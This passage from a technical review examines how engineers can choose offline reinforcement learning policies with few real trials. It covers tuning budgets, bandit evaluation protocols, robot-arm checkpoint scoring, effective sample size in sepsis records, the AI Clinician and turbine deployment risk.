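Kurenkov and Kolesnikov therefore ran their own comparison of cloning, CQL and TD3+BC, with equal search budgets, on stock trading, energy storage in buildings, and the Industrial Benchmark. Cloning was again competitive when few trials were available. However, they averaged the returns for each combination of settings over three seeds, so their results leave out much of the random variation that an engineer who runs each combination once would face.

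More trials changed the ranking in other cases too. On Walker2d, CQL was ahead of PLAS only up to nine or ten trials. Methods for selecting policies from the log also changed rank, and with few trials, random choice could compete with all of them. On the Industrial Benchmark and the building task, preferring policies whose actions were closest to the logged ones often worked reasonably well. That rule is unlikely to find the best policy, but it tends to avoid very bad ones.

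In a much larger study, Omi and colleagues found that results depended on the tuning budget in a similar way. On continuous-control tasks, most of the improvement in an algorithm's best score came within the first 25 to 50 combinations of settings, but the ranking of algorithms took more combinations to settle. The researchers tested each policy for 100 episodes, so testing 25 to 50 combinations this way on a real plant would take 2,500 to 5,000 episodes.

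### How many episodes one trial needs

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov count the policies tested rather than the episodes, and let the researcher decide how long to test each policy. Their own tests ran for 100 episodes, and those of Qin and colleagues ran for 1,000. When policies are tested on a turbine, the length of each test matters as much as the number of policies tested.

Suppose one controller is truly 10 points better than another, and the return of each varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 30. The engineers test both and keep the one with the higher average:

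| Episodes per controller | Chance of keeping the better one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 49 | 95% |

If the controllers differ by only 5 points, each needs about 195 episodes for the same 95%. The engineers can save episodes by testing clearly bad controllers only briefly and using the rest on the promising ones.

Jackson and colleagues build this idea into their evaluation protocol, which counts single episodes:

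1. Train policies with settings and seeds drawn at random from a fixed range. In their experiments they trained 20 policies per algorithm and dataset.
2. Run each policy for many episodes in the simulator and store the returns.
3. Draw eight of the policies and let a bandit algorithm choose which to test next. Each test reveals one stored return.
4. After each test, note the true average of the policy that currently looks best.
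5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times (they used 500 repetitions) and average the results.

A bandit algorithm divides a limited number of tests among several options. The type used here, upper confidence bound (UCB), tests the policy with the highest sum of average return and a bonus for uncertainty. When returns are scaled from 0 to 1, a common bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of tests so far and n is how many of them were of this policy. After ten tests, a policy with nine tests and an average return of 0.7 scores 0.7 + 0.72 = 1.42. A policy with one test and a return of 0.5 scores 0.5 + 2.15 = 2.65, so it gets the next test.

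The protocol requires the same range of settings for every dataset, because an algorithm whose range changes with each task is in effect a new method each time. The protocol can't count the trials developers ran earlier to find a good range.

None of the ten algorithms tested on nine datasets did well on all of them. ReBRAC, a refinement of TD3+BC, was the best for some number of episodes on five datasets, and IQL on four. Outside the walking-robot tasks, three algorithms that learn a model (MOPO, MOReL and COMBO) never ranked above sixth and never beat behaviour cloning, whatever the number of episodes. The papers that introduced these three had tested them only on walking robots.

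More tests sometimes made the choice worse. Jackson and colleagues traced this to policies they call distractors, which have a lower average return than the best policies but occasionally achieve a higher one. Suppose one controller always scores 90, while seven others score 100 half the time and 40 the other half, for an average of 70. If the engineers test each controller once and keep the one with the highest return, they will almost certainly see a 100 and choose a distractor. Their choice then has an expected value of about 70, compared with 72.5 for a random choice. With ten episodes per controller, the chance that any distractor's average exceeds 90 falls to about 7%. Expected online performance can't show this effect, because it is calculated as if each trial measured a policy's true value exactly.

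Other researchers have since adopted the protocol. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used it to compare a new method with HIQL. The new method stayed ahead at every budget up to 200 policy evaluations, so the ranking does not always depend on the budget. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method has an expected success rate of 65% after a single test episode on one maze task. The best of three competitors reached 53% after tuning for each task. Gains beyond 35 episodes were small. An algorithm that works with almost any setting in its range is especially useful to engineers who can't tune it.

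### Choosing which policy to try next

The bandit in this protocol begins with no information about the policies, although the engineers have a log. Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Active Offline Policy Selection*, use the log to decide where to begin:

1. Estimate every candidate's value from the log, by default with fitted Q evaluation.
2. Measure how similar the candidates are by comparing their actions in the same logged states.
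3. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts each candidate's value, gives an uncertainty for it, and assumes that similar candidates have similar values.
4. Run the candidate with the highest sum of predicted value and uncertainty bonus for one episode.
5. Update all the predictions and return to step 4. When no episodes are left, keep the candidate with the highest predicted value.

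The model weights each source of information by its precision. Suppose a controller's offline estimate is 80, with a typical error of 10, and four real episodes average 60, with a standard deviation of 20 per episode. The average of four episodes also has a typical error of 10, so the combined estimate is 70. If the average of 60 comes from 16 episodes instead, the combined estimate falls to 64.

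The method uses the similarity measure to update its estimates for other candidates after each result. The assumed correlation between two policies is exp(−d/ℓ), where d is the average distance between their actions and ℓ is a scale the method fits to the data. The correlation is 0.90 at a distance of ℓ/10 and 0.37 at a distance of ℓ. Neighbouring checkpoints from one turbine run would probably choose similar actions, so testing one would provide information about the others.

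Konyushkova and colleagues tested the method on 16 simulated tasks, drawing 50 or 200 candidates at a time and repeating each experiment 100 times. On four tasks with a simulated robot arm, it cut the regret of purely offline selection by more than half within 100 episodes. Spreading the episodes evenly over the candidates without using the log did worse than offline selection at every budget they considered. With 200 candidates and 100 episodes, for example, it leaves at least half the candidates untested. The active method performed almost the same with 200 candidates as with 25, because the larger set was about as diverse as the smaller one.

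They also used 36 policies for a real robot that stacks objects, choosing among 20 at a time. Fitted Q evaluation already ranked these policies very well, and the active method needed a little under 200 evaluations to beat it. Each evaluation took five stacking attempts, one per group of objects, so beating fitted Q evaluation took up to 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, they used the model to pick five of 69 checkpoints from the best policy's training run. All five scored higher than the existing best policy, by 1.6% to 5%.

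The method can do worse with bad offline estimates than with none. On the simulated control tasks, some evaluation methods, including importance sampling, had such large errors that ignoring their estimates could have given better results with 50 episodes. The engineers can't check in advance whether their estimates are good enough, although a long series of real episodes would eventually correct them.

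Continuing to train on the plant takes far more interaction than selecting a policy. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* found that its methods scored lower when it reduced the budget to 750,000 steps, especially on walking robots. At one decision per second, a turbine would need almost nine days to complete 750,000 steps.

### When a few trials are acceptable

A few trials make sense if a bad policy does little damage and the engineers can stop it in time. An online shop can test a recommendation policy on a small share of its visitors. Konyushkova and colleagues assume that the equipment has its own safety controller, which ends an episode before a dangerous policy can do harm. The low return then makes the method less likely to select that policy again.

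Without such a safeguard, the uncertainty bonus is risky because it favours policies whose value is uncertain, and on a turbine these may well be the ones that take the plant furthest from the logged conditions. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also warn that their measure is of limited use where failures are serious, because it counts only the best policy tried and ignores what the others did during their trials.

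If the worst outcome is wasted fuel, the engineers can weigh the expected loss during a trial against the expected gain afterward. Suppose the old controller scores 65 and the new ones score 20, 40, 60 and 80, as before. A random new controller averages 50, which is 15 below the old one, so a trial of 50 episodes loses 50 × 15 = 750 points on average. One trial in four finds the controller that scores 80, which then gains 15 points per episode over the old one. The expected gain is therefore 3.75 points per episode, enough to recover the expected loss after 200 further episodes. If a score of 20 also meant a damaged turbine, no realistic number of episodes might be enough.

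### A budget of one

With a single trial, the engineers can't compare the new policy with other new ones. They can go back to the old controller if the result is bad, provided that the trial did no damage, but they have only the log to help them decide which policy to try. If they choose at random, expected online performance is the average of all the candidates, which is 50 in the example with four controllers. They also have a one in four chance of deploying the controller that scores 20, the kind of risk that a low percentile describes. If they rank the policies with fitted Q evaluation, they may do much better than random choice, as in the sepsis simulator, or much worse, as on Walker2d.

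## Evidence from robots, patient records and industrial plant

Tests on real equipment include worn parts, changing light and scoring mistakes, which simulators usually leave out. They are also slow, so researchers can try each policy only a few times. Hospital records cover thousands of patients, but nobody can treat the same patient again with a different policy. The most direct evidence therefore comes from robots, where researchers can compare a policy's offline score with its actual performance.

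### Four policies on a low-cost arm

Cowling wrote two studies of the same robot arm in late 2026. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* reports how often the trained policies succeeded, and its sequel compares those results with held-out error. The studies share their models and most of their test attempts, so they are not independent evidence.

The task is to pick up a green ball from among two red ones and drop it in a basket. An operator demonstrated it 225 times by remote control. Cowling held out 25 demonstrations and trained policies on nested sets of 12 to 200 of the others. All the policies imitate the demonstrations and use no rewards. The table shows how often they succeeded:

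| Policy | Method | 12 demonstrations | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Trained from scratch to predict the next 100 actions at once | 1 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| π0.5 | Large pretrained model of images, language and actions, partly retrained | 16 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| SmolVLA | Smaller pretrained model of the same kind | 2 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Diffusion Policy | Trained from scratch to turn random noise into a sequence of actions | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

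Each test consisted of ten attempts of up to 30 seconds, one for each of ten fixed layouts of the balls. The first study scored 1,340 attempts over 17 days, and the sequel uses 930 of them, from 82 checkpoints. The operator's score sheet did not match the robot's recordings for 27 attempts, and correcting the scores lowered the number of successes from 473 to 463.

### What held-out error predicted

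Cowling measured the average difference between each policy's actions and the demonstrated ones on the held-out recordings. For every kind of policy, a lower error went with more successes. But more demonstrations improved both, and the number of demonstrations alone predicted success about as well as the error did. The table gives rank correlations between error and success, so a useful error measure would have a strongly negative value:

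| Policy | All checkpoints | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The last column applies to engineers who have a single log and several seeds. None of its values differs significantly from zero, but with only 10 to 20 checkpoints per policy, the study could have missed a moderate correlation.

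Many attempts failed because the arm never left its rest position. This caused Diffusion Policy's near-total failure and affected 47% of SmolVLA's attempts. SmolVLA's held-out error was only weakly correlated with how often the arm started (−0.18), but it was strongly correlated with success among the attempts in which the arm moved (−0.81). Cowling takes this to mean that held-out error is informative once the arm starts. However, the number of demonstrations could again explain much of the stronger correlation, because SmolVLA's success rate after starting rose from 11% with 12 demonstrations to 71% with 200.

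A comparison at 200 demonstrations avoids this problem. SmolVLA and π0.5 had almost the same held-out error (4.98 and 5.11) and almost the same success rate once the arm had started (71% and 73%). Over all attempts, SmolVLA succeeded 38% of the time and π0.5 73%, because π0.5 always started and SmolVLA sometimes didn't.

The demonstrations probably taught the arm to stay still. They begin with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds long, before the operator moves. During the pause the correct prediction is to do nothing, so a policy that never starts scores well on those frames. When Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, Diffusion Policy started in 135 of 150 attempts, up from 4 of 110, and succeeded in 49, up from 3. Its held-out error became slightly worse, although the two versions were scored on different frames. A turbine log could cause a similar problem. If the old controller left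 the valve alone most of the time, a controller that never moves it will have a low held-out error.

Held-out loss was also a poor guide to when to stop training. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn to remove noise added to demonstrations, and their loss measures how well they do this across all noise levels. On the held-out demonstrations, this loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint, a tenth of the way through training, and then rose two- to fivefold. Over the same period, the error of the actions the policies produced stayed level or fell by up to 29%, so an engineer who stopped at the lowest loss could have kept a worse policy.

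Cowling therefore recommends using action error to decide when to stop training. But the arm ran only the final checkpoint of each training run, so the study can't show whether success also correlated with action error during training.

### Separating seeds from repeat tests

With 200 demonstrations, the four SmolVLA seeds behaved very differently on the arm, although their held-out errors differed by only about 1%:

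| Attempts in which the arm started | Successes |
|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 1 |
| 3 of 10 | 3 |
| 6 of 10 | 4 |
| 10 of 10 | 7 |

Some of the difference between seeds is due to chance. The arm started in 21 of the 40 attempts. If every seed had that same chance of starting, the number of starts in ten attempts would have a standard deviation of 1.6, but the observed standard deviation is 3.6. Chance alone would produce differences this large only about once in a thousand experiments. After subtracting the part due to chance, the seeds' true starting rates have an estimated standard deviation of about 34 percentage points. This estimate is rough because it comes from four seeds at the data size where they differed most clearly. Across all five data sizes, the evidence that SmolVLA's seeds differed in success is weaker (p = 0.04).

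Once the arm had started, the four seeds succeeded at similar rates. They all began from the same pretrained weights, so lucky initial weights can't explain the result.

Cowling measured test noise by testing the same checkpoint twice, for 12 pairs of tests. The two scores in each pair differed by an average of 2.0 successes out of ten. Chance explains nearly all of this, since two tests of a policy that succeeds half the time differ by about 1.8 on average. Two policies' scores would have to differ by about six successes out of ten before chance became an unlikely explanation.

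*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* then compares the variation between models trained on the same data with the variation between repeat tests. A ratio of 1 means that the scores vary as much as chance alone would make them:

| Policy | Between models | Between repeat tests of one model |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1.4 | not tested |
| π0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| SmolVLA | 1.6 | not tested |
| Diffusion Policy, pauses removed | 3.0 | 2.2 |

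Diffusion Policy's results were the least repeatable. With 100 demonstrations, one seed succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in none of 20. With 200 demonstrations, one checkpoint succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, but in only 2 of 10 six days later. Some of the difference between seeds may therefore come from changes in the room or equipment between tests.

The study found no clear difference between seeds for ACT and π0.5. With ten attempts, the uncertainty is about 25 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed moderate differences. Averaging the weights made no measurable difference to π0.5 (33 successes in 50 with averaging and 34 without), probably because the learning rate had fallen close to zero.

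### Scoring checkpoints without moving the robot

*RACE* ranks checkpoints using only recordings of successful attempts. It is meant to correct two faults of average prediction error. The average penalises deviations that do no harm, and it gives full weight to predictions that come after a serious mistake, when the real robot would no longer be in the recorded situation. The method works as follows:

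1. At each recorded moment, measure the distance δ between the policy's predicted actions and the recorded ones. Do this separately for different kinds of movement, such as position and rotation.
2. Find the most similar moments in the recordings and measure how much their actions differ from one another. A chosen percentile of these differences is the threshold η. It is tight where successful attempts all did the same thing and loose where they varied.
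3. Give the moment a score of 1 if δ is at most η, and exp(1 − δ/η) otherwise. Combine the scores for the different kinds of movement so that the lowest has the most influence.
4. For each moment, multiply together all the scores up to that point. Average these running products over the recording, and then over all recordings.

Suppose a recording has ten steps and the threshold is always 1 cm. Policy A matches the recording exactly except for a 3 cm error at step 3. Policy B is off by 1 cm at every step.

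| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (cm²) | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Lowest step score | 0.14 | 1 |
| RACE score | 0.31 | 1 |

A scores slightly better than B on mean squared error but much worse on RACE. A's running product is 1 for the first two steps and 0.14 for the other eight. If A had made the same error at step 9 instead of step 3, its RACE score would have been 0.83, because the product would have stayed at 1 for the first eight steps.

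The researchers first tested RACE on eight simulated tasks for two-armed robots. They trained ten seeds per task, saved 12 checkpoints from each run and measured each checkpoint's success over 200 attempts. Each method ranked the checkpoints using ten held-out demonstrations:

| Score | Rank correlation with success | Best checkpoint ranked first | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.83 | 44% of runs | 0.08 |
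| Distance from the range of expert actions in similar states | 0.60 | 25% | 0.15 |
| Held-out training loss | 0.52 | 31% | 0.24 |
| Mean squared action error | −0.22 | 0% | 0.50 |

The interval for held-out loss runs from 0.01 to 0.93, so its usefulness varied greatly between tasks. RACE's top five included the best checkpoint in 95% of runs, which makes the method better suited to shortlisting checkpoints than to choosing the final one. When the researchers replaced the demonstrations with successful attempts by a separately trained policy, RACE's correlation hardly changed (0.79), but the correlation for held-out loss fell to −0.10.

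They also damaged a policy in two ways that had almost the same effect on its mean squared error. Small disturbances throughout the task lowered its success rate by 4 percentage points and its RACE score by 1%. Larger disturbances at the critical moments, such as lining up a lid with its box, lowered the success rate by 40 percentage points and the RACE score by 53%.

The tests on a real arm covered three tasks with a Diffusion Policy and three with π0.5. The researchers ran ten checkpoints per task for 30 attempts each, or 1,800 attempts overall. RACE's rankings agreed with success rates in both groups, with a correlation of 0.83 on an apple-moving task. Held-out loss ranked the Diffusion Policy checkpoints roughly in reverse but did moderately well for π0.5. The true order of the checkpoints is uncertain, because a 50% success rate estimated from 30 attempts has a standard error of 9 percentage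 points.

RACE has its own settings, including the number of similar moments to compare and the percentile for the threshold. In simulation, settings adapted to each task gave an average correlation of 0.80, while one shared set gave 0.69. The real-robot results used task-specific settings. Engineers who can't run the policies have no way to tell which settings rank those policies best, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to what they can expect.

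All these rankings compare checkpoints within one training run, so they are evidence about when to stop training, not which seed to choose. RACE would probably also miss a policy that never starts moving the arm, because, like held-out error, it tests the policy on moments recorded during attempts in which the arm did move.

The larger obstacle for the turbine engineers is that RACE uses the recorded behaviour as its standard. It lowers the score of any action well outside the range of similar recorded actions, even if that action would save fuel. This makes sense for imitating a skilled operator, but not for finding a controller that improves on a mediocre operator.

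### Robot policies that barely changed with the seed

Other experiments on a real arm found almost no difference between seeds. In *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022) compared behaviour cloning with three offline reinforcement learning algorithms on four tasks: reaching a position, and sliding, lifting or placing a heavy glass lid. The study took more than 800 hours of robot time. They first trained every policy with the same seed, then retrained the best and some of the second-best with two more seeds. Scores changed by less than 1% for about 60% of the retrained policies and by less than 2% for about 90%. The largest change was 6%.

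These changes are smaller than test noise alone should produce. Zhou and colleagues tested each policy on 12 attempts. On the sliding task, the best policy's scores averaged 0.767, with a standard deviation of 0.065. If two equally good policies each made 12 independent attempts with that spread, their averages would differ by more than 2% over half the time. The policies may have started from similar positions, which would cancel some of the noise. Zhou and colleagues may also have compared the original score with an average over all three seeds, which would make the changes look smaller.

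Several differences could explain why results were consistent across these seeds but not across SmolVLA's. The training data came from a scripted controller that usually succeeded, and the task description mentioned no long pauses. The rewards could also give partial credit, so a slightly worse attempt scored slightly lower instead of counting as a complete failure.

The choice of policies to retrain also matters. Zhou and colleagues retrained policies only for their most successful combinations of algorithm and settings, which leaves out those most likely to be unstable. The arm crashed violently with six of the others, out of 64 combinations of task, algorithm and input or output format in total. All six were offline reinforcement learning policies that commanded absolute joint positions. On the lifting task, the algorithm IQL crashed with one such format but scored 0.880, the best result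 for that task in the comparison, when it commanded changes in position.

The study therefore suggests only that a combination that already works well on the arm may keep working with a new seed. Finding such combinations required running policies on the arm, including the ones that crashed.

### Choosing a seed by adding noise

Robustness to small errors is another possible basis for choosing a seed. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies by trial and error in a simulator, then trained camera-based policies to copy them and ran these on a real arm. Policies trained with different seeds learned different techniques. In a peg-insertion task, some policies turned the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This worked in the simulator, but the real gripper could not reliably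 match the timing it required.

Yin and colleagues trained policies with several random seeds, added random noise to each policy's actions in the simulator, and kept the one that succeeded most often. They report that this success rate correlates well with performance on the real arm, but give no figure.

Their results for the camera-based policies show why success in a simulator without such a test can mislead:

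| Task | Success in the simulator | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 55% | 85% (35 of 41) |
| Screwing in a table leg | 44% | 56% (31 of 55) |
| Inserting a drawer | 84% | 15% (8 of 52) |

The drawer policy was the best of the three in the simulator and by far the worst on the arm. Yin and colleagues say even small control errors can ruin the flipping motion this task needs. The table compares tasks, not seeds, so it does not test the selection method.

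The idea fits the earlier finding by Rahn and colleagues that policies with the same average return can differ greatly in how easily a small change makes them fail. But the noise test needs a simulator that already resembles the robot. The turbine engineers could run the test only in a model learned from their log, and the noise would push the plant into unfamiliar states, where such a model is least reliable.

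### Effective sample size in patient records

In medicine, researchers usually have to judge a policy from records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way. If few patients received the treatment that the policy recommends, a high estimate may depend on one or two people. Effective sample size measures this. With importance-sampling weights w₁ to w_n, it is

(w₁ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + … + w_n²)

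If 100 patients have equal weights, the effective sample size is 100. If one patient has all the weight, it is 1, no matter how many other patients are in the records. If two patients have 88% and 12% of the weight, the effective sample size is 1.27.

Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, found a case almost exactly like the last one. They used intensive-care records of 14,971 patients with sepsis. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and 0 otherwise, so a policy's value is its survival rate in per cent. The researchers trained several algorithms, chose a policy from each using 2,994 patients, and estimated its value on another 2,995:

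| Algorithm | Estimated survival | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PQL, a cautious method based on value functions | 96.3% | 57% to 100% | 1.27 |
| POELA, the researchers' own method | 87.6% | 85% to 90% | 528 |
| BCQ | 83.3% | 57% to 100% | 9 |
| Doctors' actual treatment | 81.1% | 80% to 82% | 2,995 |

An engineer who looked only at the first column of results would choose PQL's policy. Its estimate is 15 points above the doctors' result, but is based on the equivalent of little more than one patient's data.

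Liu and colleagues therefore considered only policies with an effective sample size of at least 200 on the patients used for selection. Under this rule, the estimate for PQL's chosen policy was 27%. When they could also pick from intermediate checkpoints, it was 84%. The estimate for PQL therefore ranged from 27% to 96%, depending on the rule for choosing the policy. Nobody treated a patient with any of these policies, so we can't tell from the records which choice was best.

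A large effective sample size also doesn't prove that a policy is good. The surest way to get one is to copy the doctors, because the records show their own treatment decisions. Requiring a minimum size removes the least reliable estimates, but it also excludes any policy that differs greatly from current practice, even one that would save more lives.

The weights add further uncertainty, because the records don't contain the probability that a doctor would choose each treatment. Liu and colleagues estimated this probability from the 100 most similar patients. When they repeated the experiment using a neural network to estimate it, POELA's estimated survival fell from 92% to 86%. Another algorithm's fell from 87%, which was above the doctors' result, to 80%, which was below it.

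### Policies that avoid the sickest patients

Importance sampling gives a fair estimate for a policy chosen in advance, but a training algorithm that searches for the highest estimate can find a policy that scores well only because the estimate leaves out some patients. Suppose five mildly ill patients survive and five severely ill patients die. If a policy agrees with the doctors on the mild cases but recommends a different treatment for the severe ones, the severe cases get a weight of zero. The policy's estimated survival is 100%, although it would have to treat severe cases too, and the records contain no evidence that its treatment would have saved any of them.

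Liu and colleagues argue that a separate validation set generally doesn't solve this problem, because new patients will include similar severe cases and the policy will avoid matching their treatment too. The effective sample size can also stay fairly large if the policy avoids matching the treatment of only a small group of patients.

To limit such avoidance, POELA lets the policy recommend only treatments that doctors gave to sufficiently similar patients. On the training records, patients who died had 2.8% of the weight under POELA's policy, compared with 0.1% and 0.3% under the policies of two other methods that optimise importance-sampling estimates. A good policy would also give less weight to avoidable deaths, so these figures alone don't prove the other methods were wrong.

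A simulator of brain tumours let the researchers check the estimates. The policy decided each month whether to give chemotherapy, without seeing everything that affected the tumour's growth. The table gives averages over five repetitions, on a scale where 0 is random treatment and 100 is the best policy found by trial and error in the simulator:

| Algorithm | Estimate from the validation data | True value |
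|---|---|---|
| POELA | 95 | 96 |
| PQL | 94 | 20 |
| BCQ | 94 | 14 |
| Importance sampling with a variance penalty | 93 | 77 |
| Importance sampling limited to the doctors' likelier actions | 93 | 77 |

The five estimates are almost equal, while the true values range from 14 to 96. Someone with only the validation data could not have distinguished the best policy from one barely better than random. The "doctors" here were a fixed dosing schedule with some random choices. PQL and BCQ did much better when the researchers gave the policy enough information to predict the tumour's response, and PQL then beat POELA. Hospital records often lack such information, and nobody can tell from the records alone how much is missing.

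### The AI Clinician

The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, which, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, is a proof-of-concept system from Imperial College London that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. Its developers trained it on records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the system assigns each patient to one of 750 states for every four-hour period and suggests doses for that state.

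The developers used 80% of the records for development and 20% for validation. In the validation group, mortality was significantly lower when patients' doses matched the AI Clinician's suggestions. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* describes this as doctors following the suggestions, and concludes that such systems far exceed a clinician's lifetime experience in improving outcomes. The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the doctors who treated those patients never saw the system's advice. The training records date from 2001 to 2012, before the system existed.

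Differences between patients could produce the same pattern even if the doses had no effect. Suppose 900 patients are mildly ill, with a mortality of 5%, and doctors match the policy for 60% of them. Another 100 are severely ill, with a mortality of 50%, and doctors match it for 20%. Mortality is then 6.6% among patients whose treatment matched and 13.2% among the others. Researchers can adjust for how ill a patient was, but only as far as the records show it.

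Liu and colleagues cite the AI Clinician's data split as an example of a safeguard that is generally insufficient because of the avoidance problem. Their objection is about how much the estimate can prove, and it doesn't establish that the AI Clinician's advice is harmful.

A later experiment used 24 patient scenarios to measure how the AI Clinician's suggestions affected prescribing decisions. The researchers chose half of the scenarios to include both agreement and disagreement between the system and past doctors. Such a test can show whether doctors would accept unusual advice, which matters because a doctor who rejects a bad dose limits the harm. Since no patient receives the dose, the test can't show whether patients would do better.

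To learn whether the system's advice helps patients, researchers would have to follow patients treated with and without it. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, says that policies of this kind need prospective evaluation before deployment. It also notes a lack of prospective studies of patient outcomes for sepsis AI models in general. Even a successful trial would test only the policy the developers had selected. It would not show whether the other candidates were poor, or whether training with another seed would have produced an equally good policy.

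### Industrial plant

The evidence on industrial control described earlier comes mainly from simulators, so it can't show how often a policy trained on a real plant's log would fail on that plant.

The closest test on physical equipment is in *NFQ2.0*, which relied on frequent runs on a real pole-balancing cart. A cart can fail many times with little harm, but a turbine operator would have to limit each trial and keep the old controller ready to take over.

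If the turbine company deployed a policy, a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead it, because the weather, the load and the condition of the machine also change. The engineers could instead choose at random each day whether to run the old or the new controller. Suppose the new controller saves 2% of fuel, and daily fuel use varies for other reasons with a standard deviation of 5%. If the days are independent, the engineers would need about 100 days with each controller for an 80% chance of detecting the saving at the usual 5% significance level. They would learn almost nothing about the other 4,999 policies from this 200-day trial.

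Reports from many plants would not fill this gap if companies published only their successes. Suppose ten companies each deploy a policy. Seven save 5% of their fuel and publish the result, while three use 10% more, switch back and publish nothing. The average published saving is 5%, but the average over all ten is 0.5%. To estimate the risk of deploying a policy chosen from a log, researchers would need to know how each company chose its policy and what happened at all ten plants.
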